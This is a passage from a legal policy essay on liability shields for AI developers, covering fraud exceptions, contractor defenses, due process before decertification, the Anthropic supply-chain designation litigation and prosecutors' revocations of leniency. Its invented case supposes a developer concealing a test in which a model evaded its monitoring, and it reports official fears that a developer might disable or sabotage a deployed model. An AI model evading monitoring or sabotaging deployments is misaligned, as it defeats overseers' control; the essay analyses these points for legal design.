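The permit rule in *A & G Coal* would also cover a developer that avoids running a test, which a fraud rule would not. That developer would lose protection for a danger it could have found and did not disclose. The rule is harsh if nobody could have found the danger. A laboratory can test water for selenium, but there is no complete list of the ways an AI model can fail. Developers would protect themselves by disclosing every danger their lawyers could imagine, producing the flood of documents the Supreme Court feared in *Buckman*. The words "reasonably contemplated" would help a little, since a mention on page 300 of an application does not show that the certifier considered the danger.

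### Contractors that know of a danger

In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned when his helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward and water pressure had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a military contractor is protected from claims over a design defect if:

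- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the contractor warned the government about dangers in using the equipment that the contractor knew of and the government did not.

Justice Scalia explained that the warning requirement was necessary because, without it, a contractor would have a reason to keep quiet about a danger. Telling the government might lose it the contract, while staying silent would not expose it to liability. A developer with a certificate has the same incentive.

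This condition is much easier on victims than Michigan's fraud exception. The contractor must prove that it qualifies for the defense. Its reasons for staying silent do not matter, and neither does whether the government would have changed the design if it had known. The SAFETY Act's version of the defense, like Michigan's exception, is harder on victims than this condition.

If the March test had concerned the product that injured the June victims, the developer would have known of a danger in that product and warned nobody. It would struggle to use a defense modeled on *Boyle*, though it could argue that the warning was due only before the certifier approved the product in January, since the Court's wording sets no date. A drafter should state whether the duty to warn continues after approval. If the test concerned only an unreleased model, the developer would argue that the test revealed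 no danger in the product people were using, and would probably win.

The Supreme Court limited the contractor defense in April 2026. A suicide bomber had wounded Winston Tyler Hencely, a soldier, at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked for Fluor, a military contractor, and Hencely claimed that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as the military required. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026), Justice Thomas wrote for a six-justice majority that the suit could continue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), the Court limited the *Boyle* defense to conduct the government had directed and refused to protect a contractor that had allegedly disobeyed instructions. The three dissenters objected that the trial would draw a court into military decisions, much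 as the *Buckman* majority had worried about juries second-guessing the FDA.

*Hencely* only partly helps the June victims. Fluor's alleged disobedience was the same carelessness that Hencely blamed for the attack. A developer that breaks a reporting rule has disobeyed its certifier, but the victims would still have to show what was wrong with the product.

Michigan's supreme court took a similar approach on July 31, 2026, in a case about Eli Lilly's insulin prices. The state's consumer-protection law exempts conduct that regulators have authorized. Becker's Hospital Review's *Michigan revives Eli Lilly insulin pricing probe* reports that the court ruled 4–3 that judges must ask whether the law specifically authorizes the conduct in question, not whether the company's business is generally regulated. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) welcomed the decision as a return to the consumer-protection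 law's original purpose. If courts read an AI liability shield this way, a developer could not easily claim that its certifier had authorized a danger the certifier never heard about.

### Choosing a test

The outcome depends on the developer's state of mind under only some rules. The table covers cases where the test concerned (or would have concerned) the product that injured the June victims, the danger it revealed caused their injuries, and the certifier's rules required the developer to report that danger. A "material omission" here means a failure to report a finding that a reasonable certifier would have considered important. The last column applies the permit rule to cases where nobody mentioned the danger in January.

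| What happened in March 2028 | Intent to deceive | Recklessness | Material omission, whatever the motive | Only disclosed dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives read the result and decided to hide it | Protection lost | Protection lost | Protection lost | Protection lost |
| A manager was told that the result looked serious and never opened the file | Probably kept | Protection lost | Protection lost | Protection lost |
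| The safety team honestly but wrongly judged the result unimportant | Kept | Kept | Protection lost | Protection lost |
| The developer never ran the test | Kept | Kept, unless skipping the test was itself reckless | Kept, because there was no result to report | Protection lost if the developer could have found the danger |

Intent is the hardest of these to prove, because few executives write down that they mean to deceive someone. Michigan uses a different test for its cap on damages for pain and suffering, which does not apply if the company willfully disregarded actual knowledge that its product was defective and substantially likely to cause the injury. Under this test, a victim has to show what the company knew about the danger, which test reports can prove, but not that it meant to mislead an official.

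Materiality can also mean two different things. Michigan's fraud exception required proof that the FDA would have refused or withdrawn its approval. Under a looser definition, information is material if a reasonable official would have considered it important. Suppose the evidence shows a 40% chance that the certifier would have withdrawn the certificate after an honest report in March, and a 60% chance that it would only have ordered better monitoring. The victims would win under the looser definition but lose under Michigan's, because they could not show that withdrawal was more likely than not.

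The certifier's later behavior would be useful evidence under Michigan's definition. It withdrew the certificate in December, about two months after the test came to light. At the same speed, it would have acted on an honest report in March by May, before anyone was hurt. The developer would answer that the certifier was also reacting to the injuries and the cover-up, and might have been more lenient in March. If the certifier had taken four months, it would have withdrawn the certificate in July, after the June injuries. An AI statute should specify whether the withdrawal had to come before the injury, which Michigan's exception did not.

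The victims may also have to connect the hidden danger to their injuries, as the RISE Act requires for a missed update. They would probably be unable to do so on the original facts. Without this requirement, a developer that hid one test could lose its protection for every product it sells. Even then, the victims would have to prove an ordinary claim, so the developer would be no worse off than a company that had never been certified.

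A strict causation rule can also remove most of the deterrent. In the earlier invented calculation, disclosure cost $0.3 billion, while hiding the test cost $0.576 billion on average if discovery ended all $1.8 billion of past protection. Suppose the rule ends protection only for injuries connected with the hidden danger, and these account for a tenth of that amount. The expected cost of hiding then falls to 0.2 × ($1.08 billion + $0.18 billion), or $0.252 billion, which is again cheaper than disclosure.

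A drafter could solve this by making the penalty depend on intent, as the EPA does with off-road engines. A developer that failed to report a material danger would lose protection for the injuries the danger caused, whatever its reason. If it hid the danger on purpose, it would lose protection for every injury after the date the report was due. A developer that weighs the consequences of disclosure and chooses silence is acting on purpose, so it would risk much more of its past protection than one whose safety team made an honest mistake.

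## What process a developer is owed before decertification

If a penalty depends on the developer's intent, someone has to determine that intent, and the developer will want to see and answer the evidence first. When victims raise a hidden test in their own lawsuit, under a condition built into the liability shield, the trial gives the developer that opportunity. No company has a constitutional right to a hearing when a legislature repeals the shield for everyone. The U.S. Supreme Court settled that in 1915, in a dispute over a Colorado order that raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver. The question is harder when an agency or a certifier withdraws one developer's certificate.

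The Constitution forbids the federal government and the states to deprive anyone, including a company, of life, liberty or property without due process of law. A developer that wants a hearing must show that it stands to lose property or liberty before a court will consider what kind of hearing it should get.

### When a certificate is property

A Wisconsin state university hired David Roth to teach on a one-year contract and then declined to rehire him, giving no reason. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that he had no property interest in the job and so no right to a hearing. A person has a property interest in a benefit only if they have "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it", based on a source such as a statute or a contract. Roth's contract ended on a fixed date, and nothing entitled him to another. On the same day, the Court ruled that a Texas teacher with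 ten years' service should have the chance to prove that his college had an informal system of tenure.

A year earlier, in *Bell v. Burson*, the Court had considered a Georgia rule that suspended an uninsured driver's license after an accident unless the driver posted security for the damages claimed. Bell was a minister who drove to three rural communities. After a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, the state refused to hear evidence that the accident was not his fault. The Court ruled for Bell because people who have a license may come to need it to earn a living. Before suspending his license, Georgia had to consider whether there was a reasonable possibility that a court would hold him liable.

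If the statute allows withdrawal only for stated reasons, a liability certificate resembles the driver's license in Bell v. Burson, which the state could not suspend without first holding a hearing. If officials can end the certificate whenever they like, as they can end a test designation under the SAFETY Act, it is closer to the one-year teaching job in Board of Regents v. Roth, which the university could decline to renew without a hearing. A developer whose one-year certificate runs out is also in Roth's position, unless the statute entitles every qualified developer to a renewal.

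The developer has a better argument here than it had under the Takings Clause. Courts treat welfare benefits, public jobs and licenses as property when deciding whether someone is owed a hearing, even though a legislature can usually abolish them without paying anyone. The government would answer that Bell could not drive without his license, while a developer can sell its model without a certificate. The developer might reply that the Supreme Court has treated the right to bring a lawsuit as property since 1982, and that a right to defeat one should count too. Courts have largely not tested that argument on a certificate that only blocks lawsuits.

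In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a legislature may choose whether to grant a benefit, but that the Constitution determines the minimum procedure for taking it away. A legislature therefore cannot promise a developer three years of protection and also deny it a hearing. It could avoid the hearing requirement by letting officials withdraw certificates for any reason, but insurers would then give the protection little weight.

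### How much of a hearing

Courts usually decide what procedure is due by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading his doctors' reports and inviting him to respond in writing. He could have a full hearing later, with back payments if he won. The Supreme Court held that this was enough, after weighing three factors:

1. the importance of what the person stands to lose;
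2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

Suppose a federal agency issued the certificate in the invented case and learns of the March test in October 2028. In the earlier calculation, three more years of protection were worth $3.6 billion to the developer. But courts also consider how much hardship the holder would suffer without the benefit while it waits for a hearing. In 1970 the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on. A frontier developer can keep selling its model and buy more insurance. A startup whose customers all insist on certification would have a stronger claim to a hearing before decertification.

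The risk of a mistake depends on what the agency has to prove. Documents can show whether the developer ran the test and whether it sent the result to anyone, so an exchange of letters should be fairly reliable. It is harder to establish on paper whether executives understood the result and chose to hide it, and the agency may need to hear witnesses. The agency may also have misread the test. An engineer might be able to show in one page that the model evaded its monitoring only because the testers had switched part of it off.

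The government had an interest in avoiding hearings before every decision because the disability program had so many recipients that they would have been very expensive. An agency that oversees a handful of frontier developers can't make that argument, but it can object to delay, since people injured while a hearing is pending may be unable to recover anything.

A court would probably require written notice, access to the evidence and a chance to reply before the agency withdrew the certificate. If the agency alleged deliberate concealment, the court might also require an oral hearing, either before the withdrawal or soon after it. A rule that ends protection after any material omission would therefore be quicker to apply than one that depends on intent.

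### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026, courts considered a frontier developer's right to a hearing after the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost its eligibility for defense contracts, not a liability shield, but the dispute shows what can happen when officials withdraw a developer's legal status before explaining why.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the government's dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions on the use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.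 On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a risk.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It challenged one designation, along with the orders of February 27, in the California court. He made the other under a 2018 procurement act that lets an excluded company petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

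| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California district court | The judge blocked the government's measures for the time being |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | The judges refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act |
| August 27 | California district court | The judge ruled for Anthropic on most claims, including due process |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The judges upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |
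| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

In the March *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had probably violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or opportunity to respond. Lin's August ruling applied the *Mathews* test in full. She found that the government had deprived Anthropic of liberty under the stigma-plus doctrine, and did not decide whether the company had also lost property. Stigma-plus requires damage to reputation together with the loss of a legal right or status. The government had labeled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The D.C. Circuit had reached a similar conclusion in August about Hesai, which the Defense Department had listed as a Chinese military company.

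Making a certificate revocable at will may not remove the need for a hearing. If an agency withdraws the certificate and publicly accuses the developer of hiding a danger, the developer can argue that it has lost a liberty interest, even if it had no property interest in the certificate.

The case also shows how a hearing can prevent a mistake. The department justified its decision in a four-page memo written after the orders of February 27. It mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Lin thought the company could easily have corrected this fear if anyone had asked. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future model, but the department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it, so Lin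 saw no emergency. The day after the department finalized the designation, one of its senior officials told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

Lin accepted that real urgency can justify acting before giving notice, as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's assets before the group can move the money. But nothing had required such haste in this case, so the chance to ask the department to reconsider, or to sue, was no substitute for notice.

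The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the government's judgment. In April it compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the 2018 act or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

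Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the department, had criticized the California ruling for discounting the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its product (Thayer, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, objected to the September decision because it creates uncertainty for contractors (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Ball and Fathom, who want liability protection that a developer can lose, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Their two positions are consistent, because the threat of losing a certificate encourages honesty only if honest developers expect to keep theirs.

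Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Anthropic has won against one designation and lost against the other, so the exclusion under the 2018 act stands for now.

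Winning on procedure alone might not have helped Anthropic much. Lin cancelled the designation partly because it also violated the statute's substantive requirements. In *Hesai* and two earlier cases, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors and left the designations in place while officials corrected the errors. A developer that lost its certificate without a proper hearing might win a new hearing but have no certificate while it waited for that hearing.

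### Notice and a chance to comply

The Administrative Procedure Act also requires federal agencies to take two steps before withdrawing, suspending or revoking a license (5 U.S.C. § 558(c)). The agency must give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify the action and an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements". It can skip both steps if the violation was willful, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

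The act's definition of a license includes a certificate, an approval and a statutory exemption, so it probably covers a liability certificate from a federal agency. But the definition ends with "or other form of permission", and the agency could argue that liability protection does not give a developer permission to do anything.

Suppose the developer's safety team honestly misjudged the March result. The agency writes to the developer in October, and by mid-November the developer has handed over the test and fixed its monitoring. The developer would argue that it now complies and should keep its certificate. The agency might answer that a missed report can't be fixed later, because the certifier needed it in March. A drafter should state whether a late report counts as compliance.

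If executives hid the test on purpose, the developer does not get this second chance. Courts disagree about less obvious cases. In 1961 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, treated careless disregard of legal requirements as willful. In 1990 the Fourth Circuit required an intentional misdeed or gross neglect of a known duty. A manager who ignored a warning and never opened the test file would probably have acted willfully under the Seventh Circuit's rule, and might have under the Fourth's. Even when the violation is willful, the agency owes the developer any hearing that the Constitution or the certification statute requires.

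The safety exception fits a liability shield less well than it fits a pilot's license. Suspending the license keeps the pilot from flying, but people can still use a model after its developer loses the shield. An agency might instead rely on the "public interest", because delaying the suspension could leave injured people without compensation.

Section 558(c) also complicates the use of short certificate terms. If the holder applies for renewal on time, a license for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency decides on the application. A developer whose certificate was due to expire on December 31 could apply in November and might stay protected for as long as the review took. Congress would have to exempt AI certificates from this rule if it wanted them to expire on schedule.

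### When the certifier is private

The Due Process Clause restricts governments, and the Administrative Procedure Act applies to federal agencies. Neither usually binds a private company, even a heavily regulated one. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), the Supreme Court considered a Pennsylvania law that let insurers withhold payment for treating an injured worker while a reviewer decided whether the treatment was necessary. The Court held that the insurers were not acting for the state, although the state had authorized the delay.

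A private certifier under the 2025 versions of SB 813 could have made the same argument. The developer would have replied that the insurers withheld only their own money, while the certifier took away a defense that state law had created. That difference is real but may not be enough, because courts have usually refused to treat even FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, as part of the government.

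FINRA does face other limits. In 2023 it tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review the decision. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred the expulsion. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot make such a decision without government review. A developer could cite this case if a federal law let a private certifier end the developer's protection at once. The certifier would answer that losing a liability shield doesn't put a company out of business.

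State courts sometimes impose a duty of fairness on private organizations. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), an insurer removed a doctor from its list of preferred providers under a contract that allowed removal without cause. The California Supreme Court held that the insurer would owe the doctor a fair procedure if it was powerful enough that removal significantly impaired an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practice. If California had licensed only one or two AI certifiers, and customers had insisted on certificates, a developer could have made a similar claim.

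Writing the procedure into the AI statute would be simpler. Congress did this for the securities industry. FINRA has to bring specific charges against a member, keep a record and let the member defend itself. The member can then appeal to the SEC. An AI certifier could follow the same steps, with an appeal to the body that licensed it. The certifier would then also know how to withdraw a certificate without being sued for unfairness. A certifier that feared such a suit might keep issuing warnings instead.

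### The FRONTIER Act's fast procedure

A fair procedure can be fast. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill gives developers no liability shield to remove, but a drafter could adapt the section's timetable for decertification.

Under the U.S. House text, the secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too imminent for that, the secretary must explain why in writing and, promptly after issuing the order, give the developer a chance to fix the problem. Suppose the secretary serves an order on October 10, 2028, shortly after the March test comes to light.

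| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 10, 2028 | The provisional order takes effect |
| October 20 | The developer's last day to apply for a hearing |
| November 19 | The secretary's deadline to hold the hearing and decide, if the developer applied on the last day |
| November 24 | The provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it |
| February 22, 2029 | A final order issued on November 24 lapses after 90 days, unless the secretary renews it |

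A developer that applies at once gets a decision by November 9, and the provisional order ends seven days after the decision unless the secretary issues a final order. At the hearing, the secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A developer that has fixed the problem can ask the secretary to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. Disobeying an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day.

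The main weakness is that the secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary appoints, reviews the secretary's own decision. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. Courts generally cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. If the secretary lets a mistaken provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful.

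The bill's ban on court review has an exception for claims that section 8, or the secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. The exception less clearly covers claims that the secretary applied a valid law unfairly, for example by inventing an emergency to avoid giving notice. A Lawfare article on the Anthropic dispute points out that courts hear constitutional claims despite a ban on review unless Congress clearly meant to exclude them. A court might therefore read the exception broadly, but the drafter could settle the matter by mentioning claims of unfair application.

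Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have prevented the measures against Anthropic, because the government gave a different reason for them.

A decertification statute could use the same deadlines, but it should assign the hearing to someone outside the body that wants to withdraw the certificate. Thirty days may also be too short to determine whether executives meant to deceive anyone. The agency could decide within that time whether to suspend protection, and take perhaps six months to determine intent.

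### Protection while the dispute lasts

The Constitution sometimes allows a suspension before a full hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court held that the test justified suspending him before a hearing. But it found the suspension unconstitutional because the state had not guaranteed a prompt hearing afterward, so the trainer might have served all 15 days before anyone heard his side. In 1988 the Court upheld a law that let regulators suspend an indicted bank official before a hearing and gave them up to 90 days after a hearing was requested to reach a decision.

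The test report that comes to light in October 2028 is similar evidence. An agency would have good grounds to suspend protection if it had the report and could see that the developer never submitted it. An anonymous allegation with no supporting document would be much weaker evidence.

Suspension could still harm an honest developer. Suppose that people injured in each month of a dispute would win $10 million on average if the developer had no protection. If the accusation is true and protection continues, the victims wrongly lose that $10 million. If the accusation is false and the agency suspends protection, the developer wrongly pays $10 million in damages and loses another $5 million a month in extra insurance and cancelled contracts. (All these figures are invented.)

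If the accusation has a 50% chance of being true, continued protection costs victims an average of $5 million a month, while suspension costs honest developers an average of $7.5 million a month. If a dollar wrongly taken from either side is equally bad, the agency should suspend protection only when it is more than 60% sure that the accusation is true. A longer dispute doesn't change that threshold, but it makes a mistake more costly. A mistaken suspension would cost the developer $22.5 million if it lasted 45 days and $270 million if it lasted 18 months.

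Officials can restore a liability shield retroactively, which they cannot do with most licenses. A driver cannot use a license for the month it was suspended. But a court may take years to decide a lawsuit over an injury in November 2028, and the dispute over the certificate may be resolved by then. If the developer wins that dispute, the statute can treat its protection as uninterrupted. A mistaken suspension would then cost the developer only the $5 million a month in insurance and lost business, so the agency could reasonably suspend protection once it was more than about 33% sure that the developer had broken the terms.

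Restoring the shield works only if courts delay final judgment in the affected lawsuits. Someone injured in November could sue at once and obtain the developer's documents, but the judge would not decide whether the shield applied until the agency's process and any appeal were over. The Anthropic litigation has already lasted nine months, so the wait could be long, and a victim with medical bills may accept a poor settlement. The statute could reduce that risk by requiring a suspended developer to pay urgent medical costs as they arise, with a public fund repaying the developer if it wins.

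People injured in June need a different rule, because a suspension in October comes after their injuries. If the statute lets the agency backdate a withdrawal to March, the agency's October notice should state the March date and invite the developer to contest it. Otherwise, the developer might defend only its future protection and learn after the hearing that it had also lost protection from claims over the June injuries.

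## Whether governments use the power to revoke

Deadlines and hearings matter only if someone is willing to start the process. A developer deciding in March 2028 whether to hide a test will want to know what officials have done to other companies, as well as what the statute allows. No government appears to have withdrawn a liability shield from an AI developer, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of promise: that prosecutors will drop a charge, that a private body may accredit colleges, or that members of a privacy program count as complying with the law. Officials have withdrawn all three kinds, sometimes from large companies. But they have often taken years to do so, and several of the companies kept their protection or got a new deal.

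### Boeing's broken agreement

Prosecutors who do not want to take a company to trial can offer it a deferred prosecution agreement. They file a criminal charge but promise to drop it if the company pays penalties and reforms. If the company breaks the terms, they can go ahead with the original charge. The agreement works like conditional liability protection, because a breach exposes the company to prosecution for what it did before it signed.

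Boeing signed such an agreement on January 7, 2021, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The government alleged that two Boeing employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about changes to a flight-control system, and it charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted responsibility. On May 14, 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing could then be prosecuted for any federal crime the department knew about, including the original one.

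The government had an unusually strong legal position, but two years later Boeing still had not been convicted. The company had agreed that the government alone would decide whether it was in breach, and its chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the charge.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and serve probation. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement that December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor. After President Trump took office, the Justice Department stopped asking for a guilty plea. On May 29, 2025, it signed a non-prosecution agreement, under which it would dismiss the charge if Boeing paid a fine, contributed to a fund for the victims' families and improved its compliance program. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) puts the total cost to Boeing at $1.1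 billion. Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant instead of answering to an independent monitor.

On November 6, 2025, O'Connor granted the government's request to dismiss the charge in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. He mostly agreed with the families who objected, however, and concluded that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. He also called the government's argument that a trial was risky "unserious" in view of the confession. But a judge may not refuse a dismissal just because the prosecutors' decision looks wrong. O'Connor found that the prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had given more than conclusory reasons, so he had to dismiss the charge.

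Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to set aside both agreements, and it refused on March 31, 2026. The court held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended that agreement. According to *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026), the families replied that this "mootness" loophole lets companies game the courts. In May, the court declined to rehear the case, and its ruling took effect on June 18, 2026, 25 months after the finding of breach.

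Boeing still faced a fine, which the government said was the highest the statute allowed, although the objectors disputed this. Some of the families supported the deal. Prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement, but they made the same threat in 2021 and did not carry it out.

Because the clause let only the government declare a breach, the government was also free to excuse one. The crash families could object, but they could not make the prosecutors continue. The June 2028 victims would be in much the same position if they had to wait for an official to revoke the developer's protection. Letting victims prove in their own lawsuit that the developer broke a condition of its protection avoids this problem.

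### How often prosecutors declare a breach

It is hard to say how typical Boeing's treatment was. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* counted 535 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements between 1992 and mid-2019. It found 38 companies that faced another federal criminal enforcement action after signing such an agreement. Twenty-four of them received at least one further agreement and 25 pleaded guilty to later crimes, so at least 11 did both. All but two of the 38 had appeared on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies.

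Those figures count repeat offenses, not breaches. A company can commit a new crime after its agreement has ended, or break the agreement without committing a crime, for example by withholding documents. A count of how often prosecutors formally declare a breach would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. Public Citizen also campaigns for tougher treatment of corporations, but its numbers do show that a large company caught offending again has had a good chance of another deal.

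Prosecutors do sometimes withdraw leniency when a company breaks its terms. Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telecommunications equipment, signed a deferred prosecution agreement over foreign bribery in 2019. In October 2021 it announced that the Justice Department had found it in breach for "failing to provide certain documents and factual information", and in March 2022 it announced a second finding, according to Paul Hastings, a law firm. A year later Ericsson pleaded guilty to the original charges and agreed to pay a further penalty of about $207 million. The case is more encouraging than Boeing's for anyone drafting an AI shield, because Ericsson's first breach, like the silence in March 2028, was a failure to disclose.

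Prosecutors found that Ericsson had breached its agreement while Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco was promising to hold accountable any company that did so. They declared Boeing in breach under the same leadership, but their successors dropped the demand for a guilty plea. A developer that hides a risk for a few years may therefore face officials who never made the threat and feel less bound by it. A new administration would find it harder to waive an automatic consequence written into the statute than a policy announced in a speech.

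### A revocation that failed in court

Prosecutors held back against Boeing, but they went ahead against the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen and lost. Under the leniency program of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the first member of a cartel to confess and cooperate escapes prosecution but normally still has to compensate its victims. According to Justice Department guidance, a company that also helps those victims with their lawsuits may avoid triple damages under a 2004 statute, while the other members of the cartel remain liable for them. The program therefore already offers lower civil damages in exchange for disclosure, but unlike an immunity, it lets victims claim their actual losses.

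Stolt-Nielsen ran parcel tankers, ships that carry several liquid cargoes in separate tanks. From 1998 it divided up customers with two rivals, Odfjell and Jo Tankers. In early 2002 its general counsel found a memo about the arrangement and raised the alarm, and the company adopted a strict antitrust policy. It then went to the Antitrust Division, which signed a leniency agreement with it on January 15, 2003. The division promised not to prosecute the company for anything it had done in the cartel before that date. Stolt-Nielsen promised to cooperate and stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to end its part in the cartel upon discovering it.

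On April 8, less than three months later, the division suspended the arrangement because it had heard that Stolt-Nielsen kept colluding until at least the second half of 2002. It formally revoked the leniency in March 2004. Stolt-Nielsen had already sued, and a judge barred the revocation in January 2005. An appeals court reversed that order in 2006 because judges cannot stop prosecutors from bringing an indictment. The company therefore could not rely on the promise until it was charged, which happened that September.

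The division argued that the statement about prompt action was false and that the agreement was void from the beginning. A government would say the same about a developer that hid a test to obtain its certificate. Kauffman (2007), in *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A*, dismissed the indictment. The judge found no credible evidence that the company had colluded after March 2002, but the opinion also faults how the division had written the agreement and how it had gone about revoking it:

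- The division had to prove a material breach, and the court read unclear terms in the company's favor because the division had drafted them.
- The agreement did not define "discovery" and gave no date by which the collusion had to stop. "Prompt" action did not have to mean an immediate end to it.
- When the division suspended the agreement, the only member of the cartel it had interviewed was one Jo Tankers employee, who received immunity for his testimony. It never asked the two Stolt-Nielsen executives it later charged for their side.
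- The division had already received what it bargained for. Stolt-Nielsen's evidence led to $62 million in fines for its two rivals and prison terms for three of their executives, and without it the division could not have convicted anyone.

Some of this would help a dishonest AI developer. If its certificate required it to act "promptly" on dangerous results without specifying a number of days, a court might well accept a slow response. A developer that had opened its systems to a certifier for a year and hidden only the March test could argue that the public had received most of what it was promised. The government could answer that the public mainly wanted access to bad news, but a drafter would do better to write that into the grant than to leave it to a judge.

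The court also held that the division could not revoke leniency over facts it knew when it signed. A certifier that accepted a danger in January 2028 would have similar trouble withdrawing the certificate over that danger in December.

The Justice Department did not appeal. It said that Stolt-Nielsen was the only company it had ever tried to remove from the leniency program, which dates from 1978 (Justice Department 2007).

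### New terms after the defeat

In November 2008 the division published new model letters for companies seeking leniency. An applicant now agrees that it must prove its eligibility and that it will not ask a court to review a revocation until it has been charged. In return, the division must warn the company's lawyers before making a final decision and give them a chance to meet. If the division revokes the leniency, the letter is void and employees lose their protection too, but the division says it would choose not to prosecute those who had cooperated and were not to blame for the revocation.

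Whether these terms were new is disputed. Hammond (2009), who ran the division's criminal enforcement, insisted in *Recent Developments Relating to the Antitrust Division's Corporate Leniency Program* that they only clarified how the program had always worked. *DOJ Antitrust Divisions Revised Leniency Program Further Restricts Corporate Options*, by four defense lawyers (Behre, Barcella and colleagues, 2009), called them a direct response to the Stolt-Nielsen defeat. The lawyers are more convincing on the burden of proof, because the judge had just placed that burden on the government.

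An AI statute could copy two of these terms. First, it could make the developer prove that it reported every material finding, which would help victims who cannot see the developer's files. Second, it could grant protection in two stages. The division gives a leniency applicant a conditional letter first, and grants final leniency only after the applicant has finished cooperating and the division has checked what it said. A certifier could treat the first year of a certificate as provisional while it verified the application. Insurers would charge more for that year, but they would know when the provisional period ended.

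It is unclear how much the case damaged the program. Flack (2009) thought it might have deterred companies from confessing, because they feared an arbitrary revocation. Hammond pointed out that the division had revoked leniency only once in 15 years, out of more than 100 conditional letters. That may mean nearly all applicants were honest, or that the division was reluctant to accuse them. A failed revocation does harm because it shows companies tempted to lie that the government can lose in court, and shows honest companies that they may lose their protection even if they tell the truth.

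### When a certifier loses its status

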